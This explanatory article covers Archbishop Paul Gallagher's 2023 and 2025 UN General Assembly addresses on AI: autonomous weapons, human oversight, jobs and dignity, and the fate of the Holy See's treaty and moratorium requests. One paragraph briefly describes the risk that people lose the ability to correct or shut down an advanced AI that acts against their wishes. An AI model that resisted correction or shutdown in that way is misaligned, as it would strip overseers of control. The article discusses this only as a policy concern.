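# Archbishop Paul Gallagher's addresses to the UN General Assembly on artificial intelligence

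## Who speaks for the Holy See at the General Assembly, and when was it Gallagher?

Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher is the Secretary for Relations with States of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope. His role is similar to a foreign minister's. He addressed the United Nations General Assembly on 26 September 2023 and 29 September 2025, and both long speeches included a few paragraphs on artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke in the general debate, the yearly series of speeches in which states and some observers set out their positions at the opening of an Assembly session.

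Gallagher spoke mostly about subjects other than AI. In 2023 he discussed the war in Ukraine, nuclear weapons, the climate, the unborn, violence against Christians, and the conflicts in Syria and Sudan. The United Nations summary of that address has two sentences on AI. The United Nations (2025) summary of the second address does not mention AI, though it refers in passing to "technological disruption".

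In these debates, Holy See speakers have linked AI to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. States have not agreed on an exact definition. The term excludes a drone that a pilot steers onto its target by remote control, but most definitions would include one that searches an area and picks its own target.

### The Holy See's place at the UN

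According to the Catholic magazine Light of Truth, the Holy See represents both Vatican City, the small territory in Rome where the pope lives, and the supreme authority of the Church at the UN. It has had diplomatic relations with the organisation since 1957. It became a Permanent Observer State on 6 April 1964, according to the resolution text in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. An observer state takes part in the UN's work without being a member. Palestine is the only other observer state, as Rome Reports' *Vatican in the UN* (2025) notes.

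For forty years the Holy See attended the General Assembly's sessions by invitation. On 1 July 2004 the Assembly made this a standing right by adopting resolution 58/314 without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004). The new privileges highlighted in UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN* include the right to take part in the general debate and the right of reply, which lets a delegation respond to other speakers.

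The Secretary-General set out the practical terms in a note in August 2004 (United Nations, 2004). The Holy See speaks after the member states and before Palestine in whichever meeting of the general debate it joins. Its mission in New York may submit three preferences for the date and for morning or afternoon. The Holy See can have its communications circulated as official Assembly documents without asking a member state. It has six seats in the hall, behind the members and ahead of the other observers.

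The Holy See may not vote in the Assembly, stand for election there or nominate anyone else. It may co-sponsor a draft resolution only if the draft refers to the Holy See, and even then the Assembly acts on the draft only if a member state asks it to. So the Holy See can urge the Assembly to regulate AI or autonomous weapons, but it has to persuade member states to sponsor and adopt a resolution that does so.

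These limits do not apply at UN conferences open to all members of the UN and its specialised agencies. The Holy See belongs to at least one such agency, so at those conferences it may vote and put forward candidates like any other participant. This matters for subjects such as autonomous weapons, because governments often write treaties at conferences and never in the general debate.

### What a general debate speech is for

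The general debate is "not really" a debate, according to a UN News explainer for the public (2024). Representatives of the 193 member states and a few other entities each deliver a speech in the General Assembly Hall on subjects they choose. The UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) makes clear in its guide, *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026), that the right of reply is the closest the event comes to an exchange.

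The 2026 debate had about 200 scheduled speeches, according to *UN General Debate spans global challenges, from climate change to nuclear risks* (Reilly, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Heads of state speak first, then heads of government, then ministers. The UN suggests a 15-minute limit, and a small red light flashes on the lectern when time is up, but nobody cuts the speaker off. Fidel Castro spoke for nearly four and a half hours in 1960.

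Each session also has a theme, which speakers usually acknowledge before turning to whatever subjects they choose. The Holy See's written texts of 2024 and 2025 both carry the year's theme at the top. The speeches usually survey the world as one government sees it, with a paragraph or a few on each subject. AI has become a regular subject, so it was not unusual for Gallagher to raise it. Reilly lists it among the frequent topics of 2026, and leaders had already warned of its misuse in the 2023 debate, according to Global Issues' *General debate concludes, reaffirming primacy of the United Nations* (2023), a republished UN report.

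Delegations negotiate the wording of a General Assembly resolution before adopting it or voting on it. Other states do not amend or vote on a general debate speech, and it creates no legal duty for the speaker's own government. The speaker can therefore ask for things that a negotiated text would water down or drop, but any agreement on those requests has to be reached elsewhere.

The speech states the Holy See's position publicly and at a high diplomatic level, so other governments can read it and later quote it back. This matters more for the Holy See, which has no vote, than for a member state, because it has few other ways to put its view before the whole Assembly on a subject of its own choosing.

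### Gallagher's office and the one above it

The Secretariat of State runs the Holy See's diplomacy and coordinates much of the Vatican's administration. Cardinal Pietro Parolin has led it as Secretary of State since 2013, a post journalists often compare to that of a prime minister. Under *Praedicate Evangelium*, Pope Francis's 2022 constitution for the Vatican's departments, the Secretariat has sections for general affairs, relations with states, and diplomatic staff. Gallagher works under Parolin and directs the section for relations with states, which conducts political and diplomatic relations with governments, negotiates agreements with them, and represents the Holy See at international organisations and conferences.

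UN and Vatican pages use both a shorter and a longer title for the same office. The longer one is Secretary for Relations with States and International Organisations.

Francis appointed Gallagher, then his ambassador in Australia, to the post on 8 November 2014. Leo XIV kept him on after becoming pope in May 2025. Gallagher still held the post on 15 September 2026, when he spoke to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body for nuclear energy and safeguards, according to Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher calls for nuclear nonproliferation*.

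The Permanent Observer heads the Holy See's UN mission in New York and speaks for the Holy See there throughout the year. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia held the post in May 2025. For the general debate, the Holy See normally sends someone more senior from Rome.

### Whose position the words express

The setting of the addresses suggests that their paragraphs on AI express the Holy See's position rather than Gallagher's personal thinking. He opened the 2025 address, which the Holy See Mission's *Better Together* (2025) reproduces, by conveying the greetings and blessings of Pope Leo XIV. He also renewed Leo's appeal for an immediate ceasefire in Ukraine, according to the United Nations summary, and Rome Reports described the address as conveying the positions of the Holy See and the pope. The Holy See (2025) lists the text on its website among the documents of the Secretariat of State. The 2023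 address backs a particular institution for AI, and the UN's summary attributes that support to the Holy See rather than to Gallagher.

Parolin's address from the year between, *Leaving no one behind* (Parolin, 2024), draws heavily on papal documents and cites them in footnotes: Francis's January 2024 address to the diplomatic corps, the letter proclaiming the 2025 Jubilee, and Francis's June 2024 speech on AI to the G7 group of rich democracies. It also cites Parolin's own statements at other UN meetings that week. The Holy See was repeating and extending what it had already said. AI takes up four consecutive paragraphs between climate change and nuclear disarmament, all on the sixth page of a text that runs past nine.

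The Holy See does not name the people who draft these speeches, so readers cannot tell which phrases Gallagher chose and which his staff or the pope's office supplied. For most purposes this matters little, because the words are Holy See policy whoever wrote them, and Gallagher, who is in charge of that policy under Parolin, presumably agrees with them.

Diplomatic policy is not the same as Church teaching. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, now often addressed to everyone and not only to Catholics, and is among the weightiest documents a pope ordinarily issues. Catholic social teaching is the body of doctrine on economic, political and social life that popes and councils have built up, usually dated from Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour, *Rerum novarum*. Its central ideas are human dignity and the common good. A UN speech has no comparable standing inside the Church.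 Holy See speeches often borrow from papal texts, which can include encyclicals, but Catholics are not obliged to accept the speeches as Church teaching.

### The speakers from 2023 to 2026

Gallagher and Parolin alternated over these four years, and the papacy changed hands in the middle.

| Date of address | Speaker | Office | Pope at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 | Archbishop Paul Gallagher | Secretary for Relations with States | Francis |
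| 28 September 2024 | Cardinal Pietro Parolin | Secretary of State | Francis |
| 29 September 2025 | Archbishop Paul Gallagher | Secretary for Relations with States | Leo XIV |
| 26 September 2026 | Cardinal Pietro Parolin | Secretary of State | Leo XIV |

Gallagher gave his two addresses under different popes. He gave the first under Francis, on the closing day of the 2023 debate. Francis died in April 2025, and Gallagher began the second address by thanking the Assembly for its tribute to the late pope. Any difference between the two texts could reflect the change of pope, but also the events of the two years between them or a different session theme.

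The UN's archive of the debate has the 2024 address in full. For 2026, Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin, at UN, underscores dignity of human person, importance of peace* dates Parolin's speech to 26 September and links to the Vatican press office's bulletin of that day. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin at the UN* (2026) gives the same date and reports that he conveyed Leo's greetings. The Associated Press quoted him in a round-up of that Saturday's speakers, which ABC News ran as *They said it* (2026).

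*Vatican's top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, 'limits' on AI* (Orendain, 2026) covered Parolin's call for limits on the pace of AI development. The headline places the call at the General Assembly, but he made it on 24 September at the high-level meetings that run alongside the general debate, two days before his speech in the debate.

The speakers do not always alternate. Parolin also spoke in 2019 (UN News, 2019), and again in both 2021 and 2022, as UN News reported in *Goodness is the best medicine for the world’s ills* (2021) and *Say ‘yes to a world united among peoples,’ urges Holy See* (2022). In 2020, when the pandemic kept leaders at home, Francis sent a video message.

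Gallagher's 2023 address was thus his first in a general debate since at least 2019 to raise AI or autonomous weapons. He had been in office since 2014, so he may have raised them before then. Francis had already brought up the subject for the Holy See in his 2020 message, which said that lethal autonomous weapons take warfare further out of human hands.

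## What risks of AI did Gallagher name in 2023 and 2025?

In 2023, Gallagher warned against letting algorithms make decisions about people's lives, and he applied the warning to autonomous weapons. The 2025 address instead names risks to human dignity and jobs. Gallagher did not read that part aloud, so it appears only in the text the Holy See published.

### From algorithms to weapons in 2023

In *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher*, Gallagher (2023) discussed AI after nuclear weapons and before climate change. He introduced AI as part of an "expanding digital galaxy" that reaches into government, social life and private life, and began his argument in Pope Francis's words.

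It begins with how people act. A personal act now often combines a human contribution with an automatic calculation, which makes it harder to understand the act's object, foresee its effects and work out what the person and the calculation each contributed. Suppose a bank officer refuses a loan because a program gave the applicant a low score. If the officer does not know what the score measures, it is unclear whether she judged the applicant or only passed on a result. She also cannot easily foresee whom the program will turn away over the next year. If the refusal was unjust, she, the bank and the program's developers can each blame someone else.

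In Catholic moral theology, the "object" of an act is what a person deliberately chooses to do, as distinct from the motive and the circumstances. Catholics judge an act partly by its object, so people who cannot tell what they are choosing cannot properly judge their own act, which makes the problem wider than legal liability.

Gallagher concluded that people urgently need to reflect on the ethics of bringing such systems into daily life. He then warned that others may use these systems in ways that discriminate against "the most fragile and excluded". He did not explain how this happens. The discrimination can be deliberate, but a program that learns from past decisions can also repeat old prejudices without anyone intending it. For example, a hiring program might mark down disabled applicants because it learned from the records of a firm that rarely hired them. When decisions are partly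 human and partly automatic, such an injustice is harder to correct because it is hard to trace to one person or rule.

Gallagher also quoted Francis's statement that it is unacceptable to entrust "the decision about someone's life and future" to an algorithm. This prohibition is stricter than the warning about discrimination because it applies even to a program with no bias. It seems to let a program advise a person who then decides. But someone who approves every recommendation has in effect handed over the decision, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Gallagher did not say how much human involvement is enough for a loan, a job or a prison sentence.

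He then said that the same holds in every situation, including the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These weapons can select and attack a person, which amounts to a decision about that person's life. Gallagher noted growing legal and ethical concern about them and said their use should comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight. He called for a treaty, a moratorium, and "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems. This wording suggests that he would not accept oversight by a soldier who routinely approves whatever the machine proposes.

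Gallagher's reason was that only human beings can truly see and judge the ethical impact of their actions and assess the responsibilities that follow. In his view, a person must make any decision to kill because a machine can neither understand what that decision means morally nor answer for it.

Gallagher's objection would stand even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than frightened or angry soldiers and so killed fewer civilians, as some defenders of the weapons think they could. A critic could reply that saving civilians matters more than who makes the choice, or that the commander who launches the weapon has already made a moral judgment and can answer for the result. Gallagher does not answer either reply in the address.

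The reply about the commander is the harder one because the human part in an attack is often a matter of degree. *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (Peltz, 2023), an Associated Press report, noted questions about where to draw the line between autonomous weapons and existing computer-aided systems. A gunner who fires at a target software has picked is in much the same position as the bank officer. Gallagher thus asked for a clear human contribution in war after saying that human contributions are becoming hard to define. These points are compatible, because states have more reason to write rules that protect the human part if it tends to become unclear.

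Gallagher, who was not hostile to AI itself, wanted countries to share scientific information for peaceful uses and to use new technologies against climate change, pollution and biodiversity loss.

### Human dignity and work in 2025

The 2025 text on the Holy See Mission's website has a short section on AI under the heading "Justice". The section opens with Pope Leo XIV's description of AI as "another industrial revolution" that brings new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

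The Holy See begins with AI's imitation of human intelligence. In Christian tradition, God created humans in his own image, and intelligence is an essential part of what they are. According to the text, AI differs from other inventions because it learns from human creativity and produces things that rival or surpass what people can do. Cranes also surpass people, but in physical strength, which few would say is what makes people human.

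The address does not explain why it matters if a machine surpasses people, but an earlier section suggests an answer. There the Holy See describes each person's dignity as "inherent and not contingent upon utility or circumstance". A machine that outperforms people makes them seem worth less if society values them for what they can do, but it does not affect a dignity that is inherent.

The Holy See is also concerned that AI learns, makes choices autonomously and gives results that its programmers did not foresee. This is a fair description of systems such as chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing a rule for every answer, so they can respond in ways that nobody planned. The Holy See says that this raises fundamental questions about ethics and safety, but does not specify the questions or give examples.

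It then warns that AI may promote the "technocratic paradigm", the papal term for the belief that technology alone can solve the world's problems. People who think this way often put efficiency above dignity and fraternity, and lose sight of goodness and truth. This risk comes from human attitudes and could arise even if AI worked as intended. For instance, a welfare office might judge an automated system only by how many claims it settles per hour, and stop asking whether it treats claimants decently. The Holy See says nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency. It wants AI to serve integral development, which in Catholic usage means the good of the whole person and of every person, beyond economic growth.

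The text adds that AI "cannot ever end up supplanting human moral and ethical judgment". "Cannot" presumably means "must not", since there would be no need to warn against something impossible. In 2023 Gallagher had said that only humans are able to judge the ethics of their actions. The two claims are compatible, because people could let a machine replace human judgment even though it is unable to make moral judgments itself.

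In the section on workers' rights, the Holy See first names a further risk, that many workers could lose their jobs because of the widespread use of AI. It gives no figures, dates or occupations. It mainly argues that work, besides providing a living, lets people take part in God's creative activity, develop their talents and help to build a just society. On this view, a payment to someone who has lost a job to AI makes up for only part of the loss. The Holy See still says that society has a moral obligation to provide support when an economy creates too few jobs, but it also wants an economic system that gives priority to creating them.

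### How the two passages differ

When he discussed AI in 2023, Gallagher focused mostly on who makes a decision, and his main example was the use of force. In 2025 he spoke mostly about how people value one another when machines can do much of what they do, with work as the main example. Both times, he started from the belief that moral judgment belongs to human beings.

Each passage leaves out risks that the other includes. In 2023 Gallagher mentioned people "unjustly deprived of work" in a list of human rights violations, but he did not link this to AI. In the AI section of his 2025 address, he did not warn of discriminatory algorithms, though the Holy See wants AI rules to foster inclusion. He also did not repeat the argument about mixed human and automatic acts, and he asked for transparency and accountability only in general terms.

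The most striking omission from the 2025 address is LAWS. Neither the section on AI nor the long section on disarmament, which covers military spending, conventional arms and above all nuclear weapons, mentions them. Yet four days earlier, Gallagher had called for an immediate moratorium on LAWS in a statement to the Security Council, which Independent Catholic News (2025) published. He may have felt that he had already covered the subject. Someone who read only his two General Assembly addresses could wrongly conclude that the Holy See had shifted its concern about AI from weapons to jobs.

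Neither passage mentions deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the concentration of power in a few companies, all of which are prominent in other debates about AI. On the day of Gallagher's 2025 speech, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. She also said that few people would be comfortable leaving AI's benefits or risks in the hands of a few, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, an AI-assisted report on the debate.

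The addresses also do not mention loss of control, the possibility that people become unable to correct or shut down an advanced AI system that acts against their wishes. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction. The 2025 remark about autonomous choices and unforeseen results comes closest, because unpredictability is one reason researchers worry about losing control. But an unpredictable system can be harmless. A chess program plays moves its programmers did not foresee, and anyone can switch it off. Unpredictability leads to loss of control only if the system's choices also seriously conflict with what people want and people cannot stop it. The Holy See does not argue in the address that either might happen. Straight after the word "safety", it turns to the technocratic paradigm, which concerns how people think about technology.

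In 2023, Gallagher demanded human oversight of weapons because only people can take moral responsibility for killing. He did not suggest that the weapons might resist control.

### What Gallagher read aloud in 2025

Digital Watch's transcript of the recording shows that Gallagher spoke for about 15 minutes. He read the introduction, which says that the world must recommit to peace, justice and truth, and then went directly to the war in Ukraine. He skipped the three long parts on peace, justice and truth that come between those passages in the published text, including the sections on AI and workers' rights. After Ukraine, he went through other conflicts and crises by region, shortening many of the paragraphs, and ended with the future of the UN.

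The closest he came to AI was the passing phrase "technological disruption" in the introduction.

The machine-generated transcript contains mistakes, such as "a just and lusting peace", but errors like this affect single words and could not remove three whole parts of a speech. The UN's summary of the meeting has the same gap, going straight from the introduction to Ukraine. The length of the speech is also consistent with Gallagher having skipped those parts. He read roughly a quarter of the published text, and at the same pace the whole of it would have taken close to an hour, while the UN suggests 15 minutes.

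The cut is weak evidence of how important the Holy See considers AI. Gallagher also left out nuclear disarmament, abortion, the persecution of Christians, migration and most of the text on climate change, and several of these have been priorities of Vatican diplomacy for decades. He used his time to discuss current wars and the UN itself.

Gallagher spoke about AI in the hall in 2023. The UN's summary of that address reports his call for ethical reflection, his reference to LAWS and his support for an international AI organisation. It does not mention the moratorium or human oversight, which are both in the published text. The summary may have left them out, or Gallagher may have shortened the passage as he spoke, since the published text is too long to read in 15 minutes.

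The section of the 2025 statement that Gallagher did not read aloud still counts as the Holy See's position. The Holy See's website lists the full text as his statement at the general debate, and the UN's page for the speech links to the written statement next to the summary. The Holy See could not easily disown the section, and reading it aloud would not have added legal force.

The Holy See warned of the technocratic paradigm in its written address, but Gallagher did not read that warning to the General Assembly, and the UN's summary omits it. The warning is therefore weaker evidence of what the Holy See told other governments.

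People who use these texts often miss the difference between what was submitted and what was said. The *UNGA Disarmament Index 2025* (2025), from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, collects references to war and weapons "made during" the debate. It reproduces the whole AI section under Gallagher's name, along with the unread passages on nuclear weapons. The index is a good guide to the positions that governments submitted, but not to what their representatives said.

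### Press coverage of the AI passages

Some of the 2023 coverage made AI its headline subject. Peltz began with Gallagher's call for a pause on lethal autonomous weapons and devoted the whole article to AI. She described his remarks as among the most extensive on AI from the Assembly's rostrum that year, though Britain had given most of its speech to the subject. The Vatican's own news service covered the speech more broadly. Tulloch's *Archbishop Gallagher to UN* gave AI one section among several, on discrimination and human oversight of weapons, and mentioned neither the pause nor the proposed AI organisation. UN News' *A ‘club of elites’ will not realise the multilateral future we need* led with his criticism of how states treat one another in international bodies.

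Reporters gave AI very little space in 2025. Christian's *Vatican diplomat tells UN*, for the Catholic agency OSV News, mentioned it in part of one sentence, about the need for ethical guidelines and regulation. Esparza's *5 Key takeaways from Holy See speech at the UN* (2025) gave it one sentence near the end, on rules to keep technology at the service of the human person. Catholic News Agency's *At UN, archbishop faults nations for ‘turning a blind eye’* (2025) did not mention AI and led with the persecution of Christians. Gallagher had not read out the passage on persecution or the one on AI.

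These reporters seem to have worked from the published text, because they quote passages Gallagher did not read aloud as if he had spoken them. RISU's *Archbishop Gallagher at the UN* (2025), from a Ukrainian religious news service, does the same with a passage on Ukraine. It quotes him as saying that the war must end "right now" and "not at some undefined moment in the future", but the transcript has only "This war must end now."

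The content of the 2025 AI section may explain why it got little coverage. Its omission from the spoken version does not, since reporters had the written text. In 2023 Gallagher had asked for a halt to a particular kind of weapon, which makes an obvious news story. The 2025 section contains general principles and a request for regulation, in a text with stronger language on war, abortion and surrogacy.

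The Holy See's mission in New York also gave AI less attention in its account of the 2025 address than in its account of the 2023 one. The mission's *High-Level Week at the United Nations* (2023) named the ethics of AI as one of the speech's topics, along with religious freedom and the war in Ukraine. The mission's September 2025 newsletter did not mention AI in its account of the address, which largely covered the parts Gallagher had read aloud. The newsletter did report that he expressed concern about the use of AI in military systems at a meeting on nuclear weapons on 26 September.

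## Which rules and institutions did the Holy See ask for, and what came of them?

In 2023, Gallagher asked states to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapon systems, to halt the weapons in the meantime, and to create an international organisation for AI. By December 2026, states had agreed to draft rules for autonomous weapons, but had neither decided whether the rules would be binding nor agreed to a halt. The UN had set up a scientific panel and a forum where governments discuss AI, but neither is the organisation Gallagher described. In his 2025 address, he asked for ethical guidelines and regulation only in general terms, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has met that request.

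### A treaty and a moratorium

Gallagher made both requests about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in his 2023 address. He asked states to start negotiating "a legally binding instrument governing LAWS", meaning a treaty or protocol that would bind the states that joined it. He also asked for a moratorium until the negotiations ended.

The halt would protect the talks, because governments are less willing to ban weapons they have already bought. But it could also make the talks harder to start. A government that wants these weapons would have to go without them for as long as the talks lasted, so it has a reason to refuse both the halt and the talks.

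Gallagher did not say whether the moratorium should cover research and production or only use. A treaty "governing" lethal autonomous weapons systems could ban all of them or allow some under conditions.

Two weeks later, the Holy See was more specific in its *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023), addressed to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It welcomed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's recommendation that states agree by 2026 on a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "that function without human control or oversight". In October 2025, the Holy See (2025) urged all member states to support that deadline, and it repeated the call in a statement a week later.

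### An organisation for sharing knowledge

Gallagher also supported an "International Organization for Artificial Intelligence". It would aim for the "fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses", to serve the common good and integral human development.

This closely follows Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. The similarity may be deliberate, since Gallagher had named the treaty a few paragraphs earlier. But his proposal does not include inspections, whereas the treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

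An information-sharing body might publish research, train engineers and help poorer countries use AI in hospitals or on farms. A regulator sets rules and can penalise those who break them, and an inspectorate checks what states or companies are doing, for example by visiting data centres. Governments would probably find an information-sharing body easier to accept because it takes no power from them. However, it could not stop a member from using shared knowledge for military purposes, for example by taking object-recognition software meant to find diseased crops and using it to help drones find targets.

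In its First Committee statement, the Holy See praised the IAEA's verification work and said that verification sustains the trust needed for nuclear disarmament. Gallagher did not ask for similar verification of AI.

It is unclear where the Holy See first proposed the organisation, or whether the idea was its own. Gallagher said the Holy See "supports" the organisation but cited no earlier document for it, though he gave sources for the papal quotations before and after. In July 2023, Guterres had already told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, and had mentioned the IAEA and the UN's climate science panel among the possible models.

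The proposal fits awkwardly with Gallagher's remark in the same speech that UN reform should not rest primarily on multiplying "meetings, speeches, structures or institutions". The First Committee statement likewise warned that duplicate institutions on cyberspace would strain small delegations. A new organisation could still be justified if no existing one can do the work, but Gallagher did not explain why an existing agency would not be enough. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had already adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

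### The requests of September 2025

The Holy See (2025) calls for "clear ethical guidelines and regulatory frameworks" for AI to safeguard human dignity, ensure transparency, promote accountability and foster inclusion.

The address does not explain these aims. Transparency could mean telling a loan applicant that a program scored her and why, while accountability would require someone to be responsible for the score. Inclusion might refer to poor people within a country or to poor countries. Guidelines are usually voluntary and regulation usually compulsory, but the address does not specify which aims each would cover.

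The Holy See names no treaty, institution or deadline for any of this, and does not say whether governments, companies or the UN should write the rules. It is more specific on other subjects in the same address, where it calls for an international ban on surrogacy, urges states to implement three named nuclear treaties in full, and proposes a global fund against poverty paid for from military budgets. The European Union had already adopted a broad AI law in 2024, so arguably some governments had met the request before the Holy See made it.

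Four days earlier, Gallagher had been much more concrete about weapons, in a Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had convened. His statement supports an immediate moratorium on "the development or use of LAWS" and a treaty to keep decisions over life and death under meaningful human control (Holy See, 2025). Unlike the 2023 request, it explicitly covers development. That would make a moratorium harder to check, because outsiders who can see a drone can't necessarily see the software a laboratory is writing for it.

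Gallagher also warned the Council about AI in nuclear command and control, the system of people, computers and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. He said AI adds unknown risks to those of nuclear deterrence itself, and that military AI in general raises the possibility of miscalculation. For example, a program might mistake a harmless event for incoming missiles when a president has only minutes to decide.

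Gallagher asked the Council to pay close attention to scientific progress and to recognise that technology replacing human judgment in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries". He did not propose a specific rule on nuclear command, such as a promise that only people may order a launch. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Holy See was still raising the subject a year after his request, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*.

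### What states decided about autonomous weapons

Most of the diplomacy on LAWS takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through added protocols, including one that bans lasers designed to blind people. The Holy See is a party to the convention, so it can participate fully in these decisions, unlike in the General Assembly.

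*Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called the convention's November 2026 review conference the "clearest path available" to treaty negotiations. Pope Leo also appealed to the states due to meet there.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted a new law and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single state can block a decision. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks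 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakening to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Reporters described this result differently. Bot Mutiny wrote that the talks had collapsed, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's milder headline reported an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment. Both descriptions are fair, because states have moved from having government experts work on elements of an instrument to agreeing to write the instrument itself, but any party can still stop it from becoming a treaty.

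Gallagher's request for negotiations has succeeded only in part. He asked for talks on a binding instrument, but states agreed to negotiate one that might not be binding. They will also almost certainly miss the 2026 deadline that the Holy See supported.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the consent of Russia or the United States, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and states can leave treaties of this kind. In October 2025, the Holy See expressed grave concern about recent withdrawals from the landmine convention.

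The moratorium has made less progress. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that Monsignor Daniel Pacho, a Vatican diplomat, repeated the request in February at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. The article also reports that a month earlier, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the armed forces to incorporate AI and autonomy more fully into military planning.

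In a position paper for the November conference, summarised in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Holy See again asked for a moratorium. This time it also asked for an explicit ban on systems that attack people and on any likely to kill or injure people by accident. The second ban would be stricter than the laws of war, which allow an attack likely to kill some civilians if the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

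There is no good evidence that Gallagher's addresses brought about the Geneva decision. States had been discussing LAWS there for about ten years when he raised the subject in 2023, and many governments, the Red Cross and Guterres were asking for much the same thing. The Holy See supported a large campaign, and nobody can separate its influence from the others'.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

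In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) traced the UN's new AI institutions to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. In 2023, Gallagher had called for dialogue among "all actors" in the discussions around the compact. Those discussions were already under way, so his remark is not evidence that he influenced the result.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. In June 2026, the Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel's mission as a way to give AI governance a sound scientific foundation.

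The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss how to manage AI. Baerbock launched it on 25 September 2025, the date of Gallagher's Security Council statement, and said it aimed to give every country a voice. The UN held the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel was due to present its first annual report.

The panel is closer to Gallagher's proposal than the Dialogue is, because it makes scientific knowledge about AI available to every government. The Dialogue is a series of meetings, and Gallagher was asking for a permanent organisation. But the panel only assesses the technology, while his organisation would also help governments exchange technical information. A health ministry could learn from the panel's report how reliable diagnostic systems are, but would have to look elsewhere for help in building one.

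Neither institution regulates AI or inspects anyone, so they also do not provide the "regulatory frameworks" that the 2025 address called for. They could help governments write such rules, for example by showing which risks are well established.

### The objections of opposing states

Russia and the United States have long argued that a new weapons treaty is unnecessary because international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. Under that law, an army may not use an autonomous drone to attack civilians, just as it may not use a rifle to do so.

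The Holy See replied to this argument in its 2023 First Committee statement. It said that only humans, who have individual consciences, can ensure that weapons are used lawfully. On this view, existing law is insufficient because it assumes that a person makes the judgments it requires, and a new treaty is needed to keep a person in that role. A critic could answer that commanders already have a duty to use only weapons they can control. The disagreement is then about whether that general duty is clear enough, and a treaty could at least specify what control means.

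Another objection is that law-abiding states would give up an advantage to rivals who cheat or never join. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because autonomy depends largely on software. A state could keep a remotely piloted drone within the rules in peacetime and install an autonomous mode when war began. Defenders also need some systems, such as those that shoot down missiles, to react faster than a person can.

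The Holy See replies that the competition is itself dangerous. In its position paper for Geneva, it warned that algorithms on opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". This gives rivals a shared reason to accept limits, since neither side would want its machines to start a war. States could still cheat, however, and when Gallagher asked for a treaty, he did not say how they would verify compliance. The prohibition on targeting people partly addresses the point about missile defence, because a system that fires only at incoming missiles does not target anyone.

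The US also opposes central governance of AI outside the military field. In the Security Council debate of September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The case for this position is that a world body could slow useful inventions and that authoritarian governments would help to write its rules.

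The objection hardly applies to the organisation Gallagher proposed in 2023, which would not control anything. But the US has another reason to oppose that organisation. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and would not want the "fullest possible exchange" with a military rival, particularly if no inspectors could check that AI was being used peacefully.

Other Holy See diplomats have since addressed the worry that governance would hinder progress, without naming the US. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative at the UN in Geneva, told the Global Dialogue in July 2026 that robust governance does not mean limiting AI with "obstacles for their own sake". He called it a precondition for technology that serves all humanity, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*. That September, Parolin warned that without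 governance, those with the most money and technical resources may impose their own vision of reality. This reverses the US argument about centralised control, because a few companies or countries could hold such control even without a world body. Neither diplomat explained how to keep authoritarian states from shaping the rules.

### What Parolin and other diplomats kept, changed or dropped

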